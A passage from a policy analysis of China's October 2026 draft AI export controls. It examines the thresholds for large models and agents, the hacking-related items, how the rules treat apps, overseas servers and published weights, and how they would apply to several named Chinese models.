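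A rank is also the wrong measure if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. The eleventh-best model of 2027 may well be better at breaking into computers than the best model of 2026, yet a top-ten rule would not stop its export. It could leave China even if the ten models above it were closed and nobody abroad could get weights as good. BIS's comparison with the best open-weight model was sounder in this respect, because it depended on whether foreigners could already download an equally good model. A rank is a sensible measure for keeping China's best technology at home, though.

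### Models defined by their training data

China's 2021 Data Security Law defines "core data" as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" is a broader, less sensitive category. The draft would ban exports of large models that companies train on core data and offer as a service, and would restrict exports of those trained on important data.

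The reason is presumably that models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a foreigner who has the weights may be able to extract some of that data. Better algorithms do not make the definition outdated, since they do not change what data a model was trained on. A developer with good records can apply the definition before training starts.

It still has gaps. A company that collects text from the whole internet may pick up important data without knowing it, and the reported wording sets no minimum amount. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. The reported wording also does not address a model trained only on the answers of a covered model, the problem that BIS tried to solve with its 10% rule.

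### Agents defined by scores

In May 2026 a Chinese policy document, which the newsletter Sinocism published in translation, described agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. Nearly every new AI assistant fits that description. The October draft is narrower, because an agent has to reach the scores in at least one row of this table.

| Ability | Scale | Scores |
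|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in breaking it down and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once | No more than twice the time a single agent takes, and at least 85% agreement |
| Tool use | At least 200 tools made by others | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool and 90% success when combining three or more |

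A 90% success rate sounds demanding, but it does not describe an agent that can finish a long job. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of completing 20 of them is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. To finish half the time, an agent would need 96.6% on each step.

The figure is much higher if the agent may correct itself. An agent that succeeds on 90% of steps at the first attempt, notices each failure and tries once more succeeds on 99% of them, and 0.99^20 is about 82%. The same agent might therefore score 90% or 99% on its subtasks, depending on whether the tester counts the second attempt. The accuracy figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean that 80% of the plans are right or that 80% of the steps in each plan are.

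The kind of task matters even more. Twenty steps towards booking a holiday are easier than twenty steps towards breaking into a bank's network, and Rong's account of the limits does not include a set of tasks. A developer that wants to avoid a licence could therefore choose hard tasks, and outside testers would not know what to elicit.

The teamwork score is harder to interpret. Sixty agents that take twice as long as a single agent have failed if they share one job, but may have done well if each has its own. Agreement is also easy to reach, because sixty copies of one model will mostly give the same answer to an easy question. An agent that connects to tools through a common standard can support 200 of them as easily as 20.

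Ordinary products probably exceed some of these limits already. Rong thinks the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could all need licences if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there. In March, seven months before the draft appeared, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview completed 16-hour tasks half the time. If such a task has 20 independent steps, the model must have succeeded on about 96.6% of them, well above the draft's 90%.

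A separate set of conditions concerns agents that act in real time, and an agent must meet all of them:

- It plans at least 20 steps ahead, or at least 10 agents work at once.
- It decides within 200 milliseconds in complex, changing situations while controlling at least 10 units.
- It beats 90% of people on a standard game benchmark.

This could describe software for a swarm of drones. Rong points out that it also describes programs from Tencent and NetEase that play *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. The companies could still sell their games abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making software behind them. The speed condition excludes most chatbots, which take seconds to answer. The last condition is unclear about whether the 90% refers to people in general or to people who play the game.

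### The same agent in a ministry

An agent that reaches the scores moves from restricted to prohibited if it is used exclusively or mainly in critical information infrastructure (a power company's control room, for example), defence or core government work. The ban seems to depend on what the agent does in China, whereas the American catch-all controls depend on what the foreign buyer will do. The ban's main effect would therefore be to stop foreigners from studying systems that China relies on. A foreign army that wanted a general office agent would need only a licence.

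"Mainly" is looser than "exclusively", and it makes an agent's status depend on its sales. If a firm sells the same agent to a ministry and a hundred ordinary companies, the main use is ordinary and the ban does not apply. The ministry's version may still contain details a foreign intelligence service would want. If the firm tailors that version, as with the messaging app adapted for a foreign ministry, officials could treat it as a separate product.

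### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

In its explanation, the ministry describes the two hacking items by function and gives no score. It proposes to ban exports of "AI-driven" technology for generating malicious code and mutating it, which means rewriting it so that antivirus software no longer recognises it. The ministry proposes the ban because attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure or to get past national defences. The ministry would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities.

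The ranking of the two makes sense, since finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it and disguising a virus is rarely helpful. But defenders sometimes disguise viruses too. An antivirus company, for example, may generate thousands of altered viruses to train its detector. Wassenaar members found a similar overlap with the intrusion entries. A mistake is more serious under the Chinese item, because a company that needs to send such a tool to its own office in Singapore cannot apply for a licence.

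The two items are hard to keep separate for a general-purpose model. A model that finds flaws well can usually also write code to exploit them and rewrite that code on request. If officials regarded its weights as technology for both purposes, one item would allow the export with a licence and the other would forbid it.

### Apps, servers and published weights

The ministry's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. It applied this test to the ways companies sell models.

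| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, an online service or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An automatic licence is possible |
| On a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
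| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry has thus expressly said that online access is not controlled, whereas American companies have relied on a chain of advisory opinions for that assurance. The authorities had considered going much further. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, refers to a July Reuters report that they had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The ministry's statement on online access mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners an app that runs on a prohibited one.

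The United States requires no permission to publish a new model's weights, but the Chinese draft treats publication as an export and requires a licence if the model is over the limits. The licence would be automatic, and the ministry describes the process as close to "export upon filing". Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. Officials would still learn of each release and could later decide to look more closely. The nearest American precedent is the email notification for published encryption code, which did not require publishers to wait for an answer.

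### Four models and two registrations

The ministry has not named any model that the draft would cover. Rong applied the limits to four.

| Model | Limit it meets | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Public | Outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Public in its open version | Open version outside the controls |
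| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Public, under a permissive licence | Outside the controls |

Only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted, and Baidu could still sell access to it through an app. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install the model on a foreign bank's servers or to sell the technology outright. It could publish the weights under an automatic licence, which would end the control. The item on large models would therefore mostly affect private transfers of closed weights, which is narrower than talk of a Chinese AI ban suggests. That fits the aim of preventing another Manus, but it would do little to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners, who can download Kimi.

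According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some models. Shangyou News' *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reports that DeepSeek has registered too. If releasing a model as open source requires registration, Moonshot should also have registered before it published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

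### If Models A, B and C were Chinese

Model A is over the compute limit. Its developer could keep serving customers online but would need a licence to install A on a customer's servers abroad. If officials classified A as technology for generating malicious code because of its skill with software flaws, the developer could not install it there at all.

Model B is far below the compute limit, but its developer might have to check whether it ranks tenth or eleventh in the week of publication. The exact rank would hardly matter, because the worst outcome is an automatic licence.

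Model C, the protein designer, is too small for the size limits and does not compete in general rankings. Its status depends on facts that are not part of any of the American definitions. If its maker trained it on data that officials class as important, perhaps the genetic records of Chinese patients, and officials regard it as a "large model", C might need a licence however weak it was. A more dangerous protein model trained on public databases would not need one.

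### The case for precision, and doubts about it

The ministry says the draft's scope is precise and limited because most items have specific technical indicators and the draft does not restrict products made with the listed technology. A company can therefore sell finished AI chips abroad without a licence for their design. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, adds in a Shangyou News commentary that with numerical indicators, companies do not have to guess at officials' intentions and officials can concentrate on the real risks. It contrasts this approach with the American practice of treating countries differently. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries kept adjusting the AI items during drafting to keep up with the industry.

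This argument is convincing for parameters and compute, which a developer can count, but much weaker for the agent scores. Without named tasks, a percentage leaves about as much to judgement as the phrase "advanced agent" would, even though it looks as exact as a parameter count. The lawyers themselves now want clearer operating instructions.

Foreign advisers worry more about the reach of the rules. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, who thinks the scope is broad and will take time to assess, but notes that a control is usually not a ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, warned that registration could affect investments, patent deals and company sales that are not normally considered technology exports. Her point is hard to dismiss, because a change of owner triggers the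 duty to register even if every engineer and server stays in China.

The ministry has also promised to remove technology that is no longer advanced. This would answer the complaint that ordinary products will soon exceed the size limits and agent scores. But "no longer advanced" is the wrong test for the hacking items, because old malicious code still works on computers that nobody has updated. The pace of revision is also a problem. The edition that CSET translated dates from fifteen months before the draft, and Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, or about ninefold over fifteen months.
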